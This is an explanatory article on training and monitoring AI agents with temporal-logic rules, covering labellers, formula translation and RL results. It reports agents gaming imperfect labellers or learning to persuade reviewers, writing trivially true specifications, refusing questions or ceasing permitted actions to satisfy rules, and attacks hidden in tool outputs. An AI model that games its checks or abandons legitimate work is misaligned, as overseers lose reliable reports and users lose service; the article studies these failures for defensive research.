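*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) used Gumbel-softmax sampling to train networks that predict the remaining steps of a business process. Because the networks had learned from traces of definite events, feeding their own probabilities back in as the next input could produce unpredictable results. Gumbel-softmax samples at a low temperature look much more like those traces.

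Their *global* loss is computed on whole traces. The network generates several soft continuations of a trace, DeepDFA computes the probability that each one satisfies the rule, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability. It works for any LTLf rule, but it is noisy and sensitive to early mistakes in the generated traces.

Their *local* loss needs no sampling. It goes through a recorded trace and adds up, at each step, the probability the network gives to events that would break the rule for good. For a weak until and a recorded trace that keeps the rule, this comes to

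$$L_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,:\,\text{waiting}} \log\big(1 - p_t(X)\big).$$

Each step before Y gets its own gradient, which lowers the chance of X, and steps after Y get none. For a strong until, ending the trace before Y occurs also counts as a fatal event. But the local loss trains the network only on recorded histories, and the network may behave differently in situations it creates itself. On three real-world datasets, adding a logic loss made the predictions more accurate and more likely to satisfy the rules.

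In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) applied the global loss to agents. They trained two kinds of transformer only on recorded runs. A Decision Transformer generates behavior to match a requested reward, and a Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence. The environment, ColourBomb, is a grid with walls, bombs and colored goals. Each step carries a small penalty, and reaching a goal or a bomb ends the run.

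One rule was to avoid all bombs. The other also required the agent to reach a goal, so in this environment it amounts to the strong until "no bomb until a goal". The weight $\alpha$ sets the logic loss's share of the total loss. For each rule, the table compares training without the logic loss to the setting the researchers highlight.

| Model and rule | $\alpha$ | Kept the rule | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb | Return |
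|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, either rule | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.46 |
| | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% | −0.78 |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.93 |
| | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% | −0.79 |
| Trajectory Transformer, goal without bombs | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.93 |
| | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% | −0.90 |

The Decision Transformer's improvement is large but abrupt. It kept hitting bombs up to $\alpha = 0.4$. At 0.6 it avoided them but never reached a goal, so it satisfied the first rule vacuously. It managed both only at 0.8. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less, and Ansarifard and colleagues don't know why. They ran each setting three times, on a single small grid. They also list runtime overhead among the results but give no figures for it.

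Because there was no live environment during training, the model had to generate the sampled trajectories itself. If a model predicts states as well as actions, it can reduce the logic loss either by choosing safer actions or by predicting that a dangerous action leads to a safe state. The ordinary prediction loss discourages the second option, but it gets only a fifth of the total weight when the logic loss is weighted at 0.8. Ansarifard and colleagues report no test that distinguishes between the two.

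### Automaton or formula?

In the worst case, an automaton's number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the LTLf formula, although in practice it is often small. The automaton also has to process the trace one step at a time. Andreoni and colleagues evaluate the formula directly instead of using an automaton. They compared this method with NeSyA and with FuzzyA, an automaton that uses fuzzy truth values. The table shows how many seconds each method spent evaluating the logic per pass through the training data.

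| Rules | Steps | Direct | FuzzyA | NeSyA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different rules combined, digit images | 2–10 | 0.07 | 4.86 | 10.38 |
| Two rules of the form "every A is followed by B" | 200 | 0.008 | 3.69 | 5.89 |
| Four rules of the form "no B before A" | 200 | 1.57 | 23.84 | 32.58 |

The rule "no B before A" is a weak until. Direct evaluation is slower for this rule than for the others because the software evaluates an until one step at a time, but can evaluate "always" and "eventually" for all steps at once. On the last task, direct evaluation was still about 15 times faster than FuzzyA and 21 times faster than NeSyA. It also judged 94.7% of the sequences correctly, compared with 86.3% for FuzzyA and 92.9% for NeSyA. On most of the easier tasks, the three methods were about equally accurate.

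An automaton for a single "never do X until Y" rule needs only three states, but size becomes a problem when an agent has many such rules. Combining ten of them into one automaton takes up to 1,025 states, one for each combination of waiting and released rules plus one for any violation. Ten separate automata need only 30 states in total. These give the probability of breaking each rule, which is enough for a training penalty, but they don't give the probability of keeping all ten.

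For language models, the number of possible events is a bigger problem. DeepDFA needs a transition matrix for every symbol the model can produce, and Mezini and colleagues warn that this may be impractical with the vocabulary of a large language model. With 100,000 tokens, the three-state automaton would need 900,000 matrix entries, which is manageable, but the 1,025-state one would need about 100 billion. A single token is also rarely a complete event. An agent needs several tokens to write a deployment command, and can usually write it in many ways.

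### A browser, a shell or a person

To differentiate a temporal rule all the way back to a language-model agent's parameters, every link between them would need a derivative:

| Link | Is there a derivative? |
|---|---|
| Parameters to token probabilities | yes |
| Token probabilities to a chosen token | approximately, with Gumbel-softmax |
| Tokens to an executed tool call | no |
| Tool call to the environment's response | no, for a real browser, shell or person |
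| Actions and responses to the events X and Y | yes, if a neural network identifies the events from soft inputs |
| Events to the rule's score | yes, with fuzzy semantics or a differentiable automaton |

The middle links are the hard ones. A shell can only run one definite command, not a mix of 65% "deploy" and 35% "wait". Changing a single character can also turn a harmless command into a destructive one or cause an error, so even if someone could define a slope for the shell's response, it wouldn't be useful.

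A differentiable model could replace the real environment, as learned dynamics models do in robotics. For a shell or a website, this might be a second language model that accepts blended tokens and predicts the response. The gradient would be only as good as that model, which would also have to handle blends that never occur in real text.

The more accurately a model predicted when a human reviewer would approve a request, the more clearly its gradient would show which wording gets approval, whether or not the code is ready. Training the agent on that gradient would teach it to persuade the reviewer.

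No published system appears to send the gradient of a temporal rule through a live browser, shell or person. In the closest methods, the gradient does not pass through the environment. For example, Umili and colleagues tested DeepDFA on an agent in a grid world that must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The gradient through the automaton trains only the network that recognizes these objects in images, while the policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

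Language-model researchers have used Gumbel-softmax, but for the model's internal reasoning. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes training a model to reason in blended tokens, using a form of policy gradient that treats the added random noise as the action. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) explains that the final answer still consists of ordinary discrete tokens, with the usual policy-gradient update.

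*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses gradients more cautiously. It differentiates the reward with respect to the tokens of a sampled text, but only to find promising edits. It then computes the exact reward of each edited text and uses the best ones in a policy-gradient update. An error in the gradient can therefore lead to a poor edit, but that edit's score will still be correct. The method still requires a differentiable reward. A model can compute one for a text, but running a command in a shell doesn't produce one.

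Even without a gradient through the environment, a developer can score finished traces with the exact automaton and train by policy gradient. The local loss is another option because it takes the environment's responses from recorded transcripts and differentiates only the agent's next choice. For a tool with a fixed name, a developer could lower the probability of that name at every step before approval. This is harder for an agent with a shell, because the loss would have to cover every command that deploys the code, including a script whose name doesn't suggest deployment.

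## Who decides whether X or Y has happened?

Temporal logic only combines basic judgments about what is true at each step. Given a list of the steps at which X and Y happened, an automaton can determine without error whether the agent did X too early, but something else has to produce that list. For the robot arm, the list came from a distance and a grip reading. For a language-model agent, X may be "this message discloses private data" and Y may be "the user has consented". A *labeller*, which can be a program or a model, has to decide at every step whether each statement is true.

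### Events that code can read and events that need interpretation

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. For 16 of them, ordinary code can check the tool calls, the replies and the database for a violation, such as a price in the wrong currency. The other four need interpretation, including the policy that the customer must explicitly confirm a booking before the agent makes it. The booking (X) is easy to detect because it is a tool call with a fixed name. But if the customer replied "sounds good, what about baggage?", someone has to decide whether that was an explicit confirmation (Y).

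Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a labeller of this kind. Before the company's coding agent runs a risky command, a classifier decides whether the user authorized it. On 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous action (X) but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent (Y). For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the change's history. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that in a later Anthropic study, the classifier would still have missed 11% of the dangerous actions.

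Models that label disclosures of private data agree with people about nine times in ten, but they err in different directions. In *CI-Work* (2026), the model matched the human majority in 88% of cases, and 38 of the 43 mismatches were disclosures it missed. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), the model matched a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations but sometimes flagged partial disclosures, which the definition excluded. Clear definitions help, and *AgentCIScope* (2026) attributes its 95.5% agreement on individual pieces of information largely to explicit privacy contracts. Without such guidance, the models also disagree with one another. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), their agreement on leaks had a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. It rose to 0.71 when the models also received human annotations of other responses.

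### A model labels and the logic reasons

A developer could skip the LTL formula and ask a language model whether a whole trace followed the rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares this with a method called TRAC, in which a model labels the events at each step and a program applies the formula. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For "no deployment until approval", a step with neither event leaves the formula unchanged, an approval turns it into "true", and a deployment before approval turns it into "false".

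The traces came from language-model agents in three text environments, where they delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or took a temperature in a laboratory. One rule was "deliver package 2 before package 1". TRAC found violations more reliably than models judging whole traces. Even with small labelling models, TRAC did better than the largest judge models. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, so a good part of their difficulty was in reasoning about the order of events.

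The comparison has two limitations. TRAC produced the reference verdicts from perfect labels, so a judge would have lost points for following the English rule where the formula differed from it. The judges were also models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

To isolate the reasoning problem, Alamdari and colleagues ran controlled tests on random traces of sentences about colored shapes and animals, so that the models could not rely on the usual order of events. The simple rule required one event to happen and another to happen later. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events.

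| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the two events, 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Smaller models fell to chance; frontier models declined |
| Number of rules, 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined clearly | Frontier models declined too |
| Number of objects described per step | Smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too |

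The models had to answer without tools. A judge that could write and run a short checking program might avoid much of this decline, but it would then divide the work as TRAC does.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are correct if the labeller is perfect, but all six models they tested as labellers made errors. The models labelled 98–99% of the laboratory events correctly. In the cooking environment, the smallest model reached 87% and the others 98–99%. For the trucks, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Since a small model and a frontier model did equally well there, the lower accuracy may come from how the events were defined or described to the models.

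### How labelling errors add up

Suppose the labeller wrongly reports X with probability $a$ at each step, and that its errors are independent of one another. If an agent never does X and Y never happens, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-a)^n.$$

With $a = 0.1\%$ and 1,000 steps, this is about 63%. To keep it at 5%, the labeller could make only one such error in about 20,000 steps. False alarms also make the real violations hard to find. If 10 of 1,000 such runs break the rule, a monitor using the labeller with the 0.1% error rate flags about 626 of the 990 faultless runs, so fewer than 2% of its reports are correct.

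The labeller can also miss an event or report a Y that didn't happen. The table assumes independence throughout and covers one kind of error at a time.

| Labeller's error | Situation | Wrong result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False X, 0.1% per step | 1,000 steps without X or Y | A faultless run counts as a violation | 63% |
| False Y, 0.1% per step | No approval, a deployment at step 1,000 | A violation passes | 63% |
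| Missed Y, 5% per approval | One approval, then a deployment | A permitted deployment counts as a violation | 5% |
| Missed Y, 5% per approval | 20 code changes, each approved and then deployed | At least one permitted deployment counts as a violation | 64% |
| Missed X, 5% per deployment | One unapproved deployment | The violation passes | 5% |
| Missed X, 5% per deployment | Three unapproved deployments | All three pass | 0.01% |

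The number of missed events therefore grows with the number of approvals or deployments, not the number of steps. A false detection of Y is especially harmful because it moves the automaton to *released*, where every later deployment passes.

Real errors are rarely independent. An average false-alarm rate of 0.1% could mean that 1% of runs contain a phrase that the labeller misreads at every tenth step. The monitor would then flag about 1% of faultless runs instead of 63%. But correlation also makes it more likely that repeated violations all go undetected. If the agent deploys three times through the same obscure script, the labeller will probably miss all three deployments or none, so the chance of missing all three is closer to 5% than to 0.01%.

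Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, show how the independence assumption can mislead an agent. Their mining robot has to collect gold but can't reliably tell it from pyrite. It gives one square a 30% chance of containing gold. If the software treats every dig there as a new trial, its estimate of the probability that the robot has gold rises to 51% after two digs and $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$, although digging again reveals nothing new. With this estimate as its memory, the robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same square, even though its training reward came from the true labels. Under the same assumption, ten vague replies from a user, each with a 30% chance of meaning consent, would produce a 97% estimate that the user had consented.

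That work's remedy was to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history. In three larger environments, a network trained to do this let the agent perform about as well as an agent with perfect labels. But training the network required data labelled with the true states of that particular automaton.

### Why confidence is not a margin

Most classifiers return a confidence between 0 and 1. A developer could subtract a threshold from that confidence, treat the result as a predicate margin and compute a robustness score for a language-model agent. But a predicate margin measures how far the world is from a violation, while the classifier's confidence reflects how strongly it rates the evidence for one.

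Suppose an agent that must never disclose private data sends two messages. The first describes a customer's home as "the yellow house opposite the school", and the classifier assigns 0.2 confidence to this being a disclosure. The second contains the company's public phone number and gets 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the margins are 0.3 and −0.1. The robustness is the smaller margin, −0.1, so its gradient changes only the harmless message.

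When a classifier judges X and Y, robustness guarantees only that small changes in the classifier's outputs can't flip the verdict. Adding "don't" to a user's "deploy it" reverses the meaning with one word, while a politer phrasing could change the classifier's confidence a lot without changing what the user wants. The maximum in an "until" causes another problem because it selects the step where the classifier is most confident that Y has happened. If Y is the user's consent and the user never gave it, this is the step where the classifier is most wrong.

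Confidence is still useful as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the events with a confidence of 0.9 really happened. Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, uses uncertain labels to learn the reward machine itself, relying mainly on the histories with the least uncertainty. Agents using these machines did about as well as agents using handwritten ones. But calibration holds only for the kind of data it was measured on. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a judge's error rate depends on the version of the agent it judges, and every training update produces a new version.

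### Training against a labeller

Let $c$ be the share of runs that keep the rule, $f$ the share of those that the labeller wrongly fails, and $m$ the share of violating runs that it wrongly passes. The pass rate is then

$$c(1-f) + (1-c)\,m.$$

Training can raise this number by making the agent keep the rule more often or by making its violations harder to detect. The second can earn a higher score if breaking the rule helps with the task. Suppose a deployment earns 1 point and a detected violation loses 5. If the labeller misses a fraction $m$ of unapproved deployments, each one is worth $1 - 5(1-m)$ points on average, which is −3.15 when $m$ is 17%. If the agent happens upon a way of deploying that the labeller misses 90% of the time, the value is +0.5, and training reinforces it. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive and knows nothing about the labeller. The optimizer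 exploits score-raising errors in smooth surrogates and simulators in the same way.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems. Zhou trained a small language model on its own judgments of its answers, without access to the solutions. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers directly did not produce this gap. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

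The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. For a temporal rule, the danger is therefore greatest when the agent often breaks the rule, as it might early in training or when the rule gets in the way of its task.

Zhou largely closed the gap by making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. Whether a user has consented can't be calculated, but a labeller could state what the user has authorized before seeing the agent's action. As a related safeguard, Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. However, Anthropic tested the classifier as a check on actions, not as a training reward.

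Training can also increase false alarms. Mishra and colleagues rewarded an auditing model for getting the booking agent to break its policies. During training, the judge's reports that the agent had changed a booking without confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check verified none of them.

Learned labels can work when the events are plain. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize basic facts, such as whether an agent is at a red object, and used its labels to run a reward machine. An agent trained only on the machine's rewards learned to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, and scored perfectly under the true labels. The researchers also trained a network to predict the reward for each whole task directly. In a robotics environment, policies trained on that network's rewards earned high predicted rewards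 but almost nothing under the true labels.

### From a sentence to a formula

Even a perfect labeller can't correct a formula that misstates the rule. Language models can translate English rules into formulas, but they are better at finding the events than at combining them. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested this on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5% of the basic events, but in one requirement it treated "unless" as a simple negation instead of an "until". For the rule "do not deploy unless a reviewer has approved", that mistake could give

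$$\mathbf{G}(\neg\mathsf{approve} \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{deploy}),$$

which forbids deployment at every step that doesn't itself contain an approval. If the reviewer approves at step 5 and the agent deploys at step 8, the formula counts a violation.

A formula can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialized translator whose output was well formed in 93.7% of cases but had the intended meaning in only 27.8%. General-purpose models from 2024 reached 7–15% on the same test. Newer results are better for simple rules. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models scored close to perfect on most requirements and did better on those with a clear "until" structure. The remaining errors can be hard to notice because wrong formulas look much like correct ones.

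*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas get larger and more deeply nested. Part of the measured error came from the English test sentences, since average success rose by 9 to 11 percentage points after people rewrote 29.3% of them. Asking the person who wrote a rule what it means can help even more. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that the success rate for translation into LTL rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when users could resolve ambiguities.

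The choice between strong and weak until is one such ambiguity. Alamdari and colleagues tested the rule that after a square appears, no fox should appear until a circle does. The informal sentence doesn't require a circle to appear, but their formula uses strong until, so a trace with a square but no fox and no circle violates it. For the approval rule, a developer could settle the choice by asking the rule's author whether a day with no approval and no deployment is acceptable.

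## Has training language-model agents on temporal rules worked?

If X and Y are tool calls with fixed names, a program can read them from the log, and the labelling problem mostly disappears. Most attempts to train language models on temporal rules start from this easy case, and they have worked on small models and short tasks. They use the rules to compute a reward or to rank answers, and none differentiates the rules themselves.

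The most complete example is *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026). Training a small model on its rules raised the model's average compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%.

### AgentLTL's rules and score

AgentLTL records each tool call's name, arguments, result and position in the trace. Its rules combine the usual temporal operators, including strong and weak until, with ready-made conditions such as "the first search comes before the first citation" or "the agent calls this tool exactly three times". A rule can also range over values in the trace, for example "the agent eventually writes back every file it reads".

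Writing "never deploy until approved" in this language requires care. The built-in condition "approve before deploy" compares the first call of each kind and is false if either is missing, so an agent that never deploys violates it. Weak until avoids this problem, but the paper's appendix defines the condition "the agent calls approve" so that it is already true at step 1 if the call comes later. A weak until built from that condition would pass an agent that deployed first and got approval afterward. The developer would have to supply a custom condition that checks only the current call, which the language allows.

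The *compliance score* is the weighted share of rules that a trace $\tau$ keeps. If rule $i$ has the weight $w_i$,

$$C(\tau) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{broken}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the benchmark, a program carries out each task correctly, and a generator turns the resulting list of tool calls, the reference trace, into rules. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do fixed integer arithmetic. In one task, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and passes all the results to a third.

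| Kind of rule | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|
| All calls of the reference trace occur in order, possibly with others in between | 4 |
| One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| The agent calls a tool the right number of times | 3 |
| The agent takes the right branch and not the wrong one | 2 |
| Arguments stated in the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| All arguments are correct, including computed ones | 1 |

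Rules about order and number carry about 73% of the total weight. Exact arguments get little weight because one early arithmetic mistake makes all the later arguments wrong too.

Before training anything, Elkoussy and Perez scored seven existing models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed the full-sequence rule in only 15.3%. One likely cause is that models send several calls at once when the procedure requires them one after another, which a test of final answers would not detect.

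### A reward that nobody differentiates

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, using *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of $K$ runs, here 16. Each run $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and GRPO compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K) + \epsilon},$$

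where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update then makes runs with a positive *advantage* $A_i$ more likely and runs with a negative one less likely, roughly along

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{run } i).$$

This is a policy gradient with the group's average as its baseline. If four runs earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. As in any policy gradient, the score only multiplies the gradient, so training doesn't require differentiating the rules or the tools.

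The score made up half of the reward:

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,\mathrm{Acc} + 0.25\,e^{-d}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance $d$ measures the edits needed to turn the agent's trace into the reference trace. A missing, extra or wrong tool adds 1 to $d$, and wrong arguments for the right tool add 0.5. A run with one extra call and one call with wrong arguments has $d = 1.5$, so its last term is $0.25 \times 0.22$.

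The training data consisted of 300 tasks of three to eight calls each, from 15 procedural patterns. One pass through the tasks produced 4,800 runs.

### What improved

| Test | Runs | Compliance | Correct answers | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| The same, some with an extra call at the start or end | 100 | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 6.2 → 5.6 |
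| Two patterns left out of training | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| Trained patterns, new tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |

The model improved even when the tools had new names, so it probably hadn't just memorized sequences of names. Part of the improvement on the full benchmark came from the model no longer getting stuck in loops. Before training, it made about 50 calls per run, many of which made no progress. But accuracy also rose on the four smaller tests, even though the untrained model's runs there were already about the right length.

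The benchmark's hardest tasks need up to 50 calls, so an average of 9.1 calls after training suggests that the model succeeded mainly on the shorter ones. Elkoussy and Perez don't break these results down by difficulty. They regard the gain on a pattern with no counterpart in the training data as the best evidence of a transferable skill. That evidence comes from a single pattern, on which accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, or from 4 to 14 correct runs out of 30.

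Training clearly failed on nested loops. Accuracy stayed at 0% on a pattern that combines them with branching. On a simpler nested-loop pattern that was in the training data, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 14.3%, or from six of seven tasks to one. Elkoussy and Perez call the original result a "near-vacuous pass", in which the untrained model wrote very short traces that satisfied permissive rules without running the inner loop. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the untrained model's compliance of 0.956 on this pattern, because a trace without the inner loop should have failed the heavily weighted rules about the sequence and number of calls.

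### Was it the rules?

The experiment can't show how much the temporal rules contributed. The reward also had terms for correct answers and for closeness to the reference trace, and neither the paper nor its appendix includes an ablation that removes one of the three terms. The rules come from the reference trace, so the rule and closeness terms both reward copying it. A developer with a rule like "never deploy until a reviewer approves" usually has no reference trace for the rest of the job.

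Elkoussy and Perez argue that the model didn't game the rules, because all three reward terms rose together during training. That is reasonable evidence for this mixture of rewards, but it doesn't show what would happen if the compliance score were the only reward. They also trained only one small model, in an environment where tools never fail and their output is never ambiguous. The average compliance of 0.775 doesn't show how many runs kept every rule.

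### Ranking answers by formal verification

An older approach uses no numerical reward. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, asked Llama2-7B for the steps of driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. A program turned each answer into an automaton. A *model checker*, which explores every possible sequence of events, then tested whether the automaton obeyed 15 traffic rules in a simplified model of the road.

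In one answer, the car checks the light, looks for cars from the left, waits for a pedestrian, and then turns. The model checker found a case in which the light changes back to red and a car arrives from the left while the first car is waiting for the pedestrian. The steps don't include a second look, so the car turns anyway.

For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one that satisfied more rules became the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other the rejected one $y_l$. About 3,000 such pairs went into *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimizes

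$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from $p_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%.

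A model checker examines every run that a plan allows, so even a very unlikely violation counts against the plan. But someone has to write a finite model of the environment, which is feasible for a traffic light but not for a shell, and the agent has to commit to its plan in advance.

*RepV* (2025) describes a learned verifier for rules in ordinary language, so the rules don't have to be written in logic. Refining a planner with the verifier's verdicts raised compliance by 10–20%. However, a learned verifier can make mistakes, and training can exploit them.

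### Learning from the forbidden call

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) provides the controls that AgentLTL lacks. The agent, Qwen3-8B, uses bank, travel and office tools while attackers hide instructions in the tools' outputs. A program checks every tool call against written policies. One policy forbids payments to anyone whom neither the user nor the account's records have named, which amounts to the temporal rule "never pay this person until a trusted source names them".

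The preferred runs completed the task without a violation. For the main method, the rejected runs contained a violation, and Yu cut them off right after the forbidden call. For the comparisons, Yu kept the same preferred runs and changed only the rejected ones.

| Rejected runs | Share of them that broke a policy | Violating runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 37.2% |
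| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Violating runs, cut at the forbidden call | 100% | 10.3% |

The agent committed fewer violations after training when the rejected runs contained more of them, so the benefit came from the policy checks and not just from preference training. Training the agent to imitate only compliant successes left 28.8% of runs in violation. The main method needed only 113 preference pairs.

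### Compliance by avoidance

Part of the improvement came from the agent doing less. On held-out travel tasks that require a change, such as adding a calendar entry, Yu's agent went from completing 64.3% to completing none. In an airline test, the agent has to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. After preference training, it made no changes in 60 conversations. It broke no confirmation rule and still solved 31.7% of the tasks, presumably ones that need no change.

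Yu attributes this to the training data. To learn when a tool is allowed, instead of avoiding it altogether, the agent has to see the tool in both permitted and forbidden situations. The safe banking runs contained no legitimate payments, and the agent's permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. But the travel data included 25 legitimate calendar entries, and the agent stopped making those too, so examples of both kinds aren't always enough.

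Elkoussy and Perez found another kind of vacuous satisfaction in a separate experiment without training. Agents had to say where a function is defined in a software repository, and the *grounding* rule required every file or function in the answer to appear in a file the agent had read. "I don't know" satisfies this rule because it mentions no files or functions. When the prompt required strict grounding, refusals made up 91.7% of the largest model's grounded answers (about 11 of 12, out of 320 answers in total) and 71.4% of a second model's. If this rule were the whole reward, refusing every question would be an optimal policy.

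A model can exploit its reward even more easily when it writes its own rules. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model learned to write specifications for existing code and earned a reward when a verifier confirmed that the code met them. It started writing specifications so weak that they were trivially true.

One remedy is to train only on rules that require the model to change its behavior but still let it finish the task. For *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a planner first solved each robot task without added rules. The researchers then kept a rule only if that plan broke it and another plan could reach the goal while following it. For example, if the first plan tightens nut 2 before nut 1, they might add the rule that nut 1 comes first.

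### Rules that are meant to be absolute

A weighted score lets an agent make up for breaking a rule by gaining reward elsewhere. In AgentLTL's example with even and odd numbers, the weights add up to 46.5, so breaking one ordering rule of weight 3 lowers the compliance score by 0.065 and the reward by 0.032. A correct answer instead of a wrong one adds 0.225. If nothing else in the reward changes, breaking the rule raises the expected reward whenever it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 14 percentage points. The penalty for breaking a rule shrinks as more rules are added, because the total weight grows. With ten times the total weight, an increase of 1.4 points would be enough. Counting satisfied rules, as Yang and colleagues do, also allows trade-offs, since an answer that breaks only the rule about pedestrians scores higher than one that breaks two minor rules.

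*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides rewards into ordered bands. A robot plan that breaks a safety rule always receives less reward than one that is safe but misses the goal, however much progress the unsafe plan makes. Among plans that break a rule, the reward is higher the later the first violation occurs. This gives the model partial credit for a longer safe beginning, but it also favors delaying the violation with harmless steps, though never enough for an unsafe plan to outscore a safe one.

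After ordinary fine-tuning on correct plans, up to 16% of the plans in a test domain broke a safety rule. GRPO with the ordered reward reduced this to 0–2% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 0–4% for one with 8 billion. Each domain had 50 test problems, so a true rate of almost 6% could still produce a result of zero.

The bands put single plans in the right order, but they don't do the same for policies. In Xu and colleagues' version, a success earns 1, a safe plan that misses the goal earns between −0.3 and −0.1, and a safety violation earns between −0.6 and −0.4. A policy that is always safe and never reaches the goal averages −0.1 at best. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time and breaks a safety rule 70% of the time, at −0.5 each, averages

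$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = -0.05.$$

Training on the average reward would prefer the second policy, the same weakness as with mean robustness.

### One violation in a thousand runs

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one run out of 1,000. The probability that a group of 16 contains at least one such run is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%.$$

In the other 98.4% of groups, the rule makes no difference to the rewards. If the rewards in a group are all equal, every advantage is zero and GRPO has no gradient. Xu and colleagues skip such groups. If the rewards differ for other reasons, the agent learns from those differences but learns nothing about the rule. A training run of AgentLTL's size, with 300 groups, would contain about five groups with a violation.

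The signal also weakens as the agent learns to follow the rule. About 81% of groups contain a violation if the agent breaks the rule in 10% of runs, but only 15% do if it breaks the rule in 1%. GRPO can therefore work well for making violations uncommon but poorly for making them very rare. A group would need 693 runs to have an even chance of including a violation that occurs once in a thousand runs.

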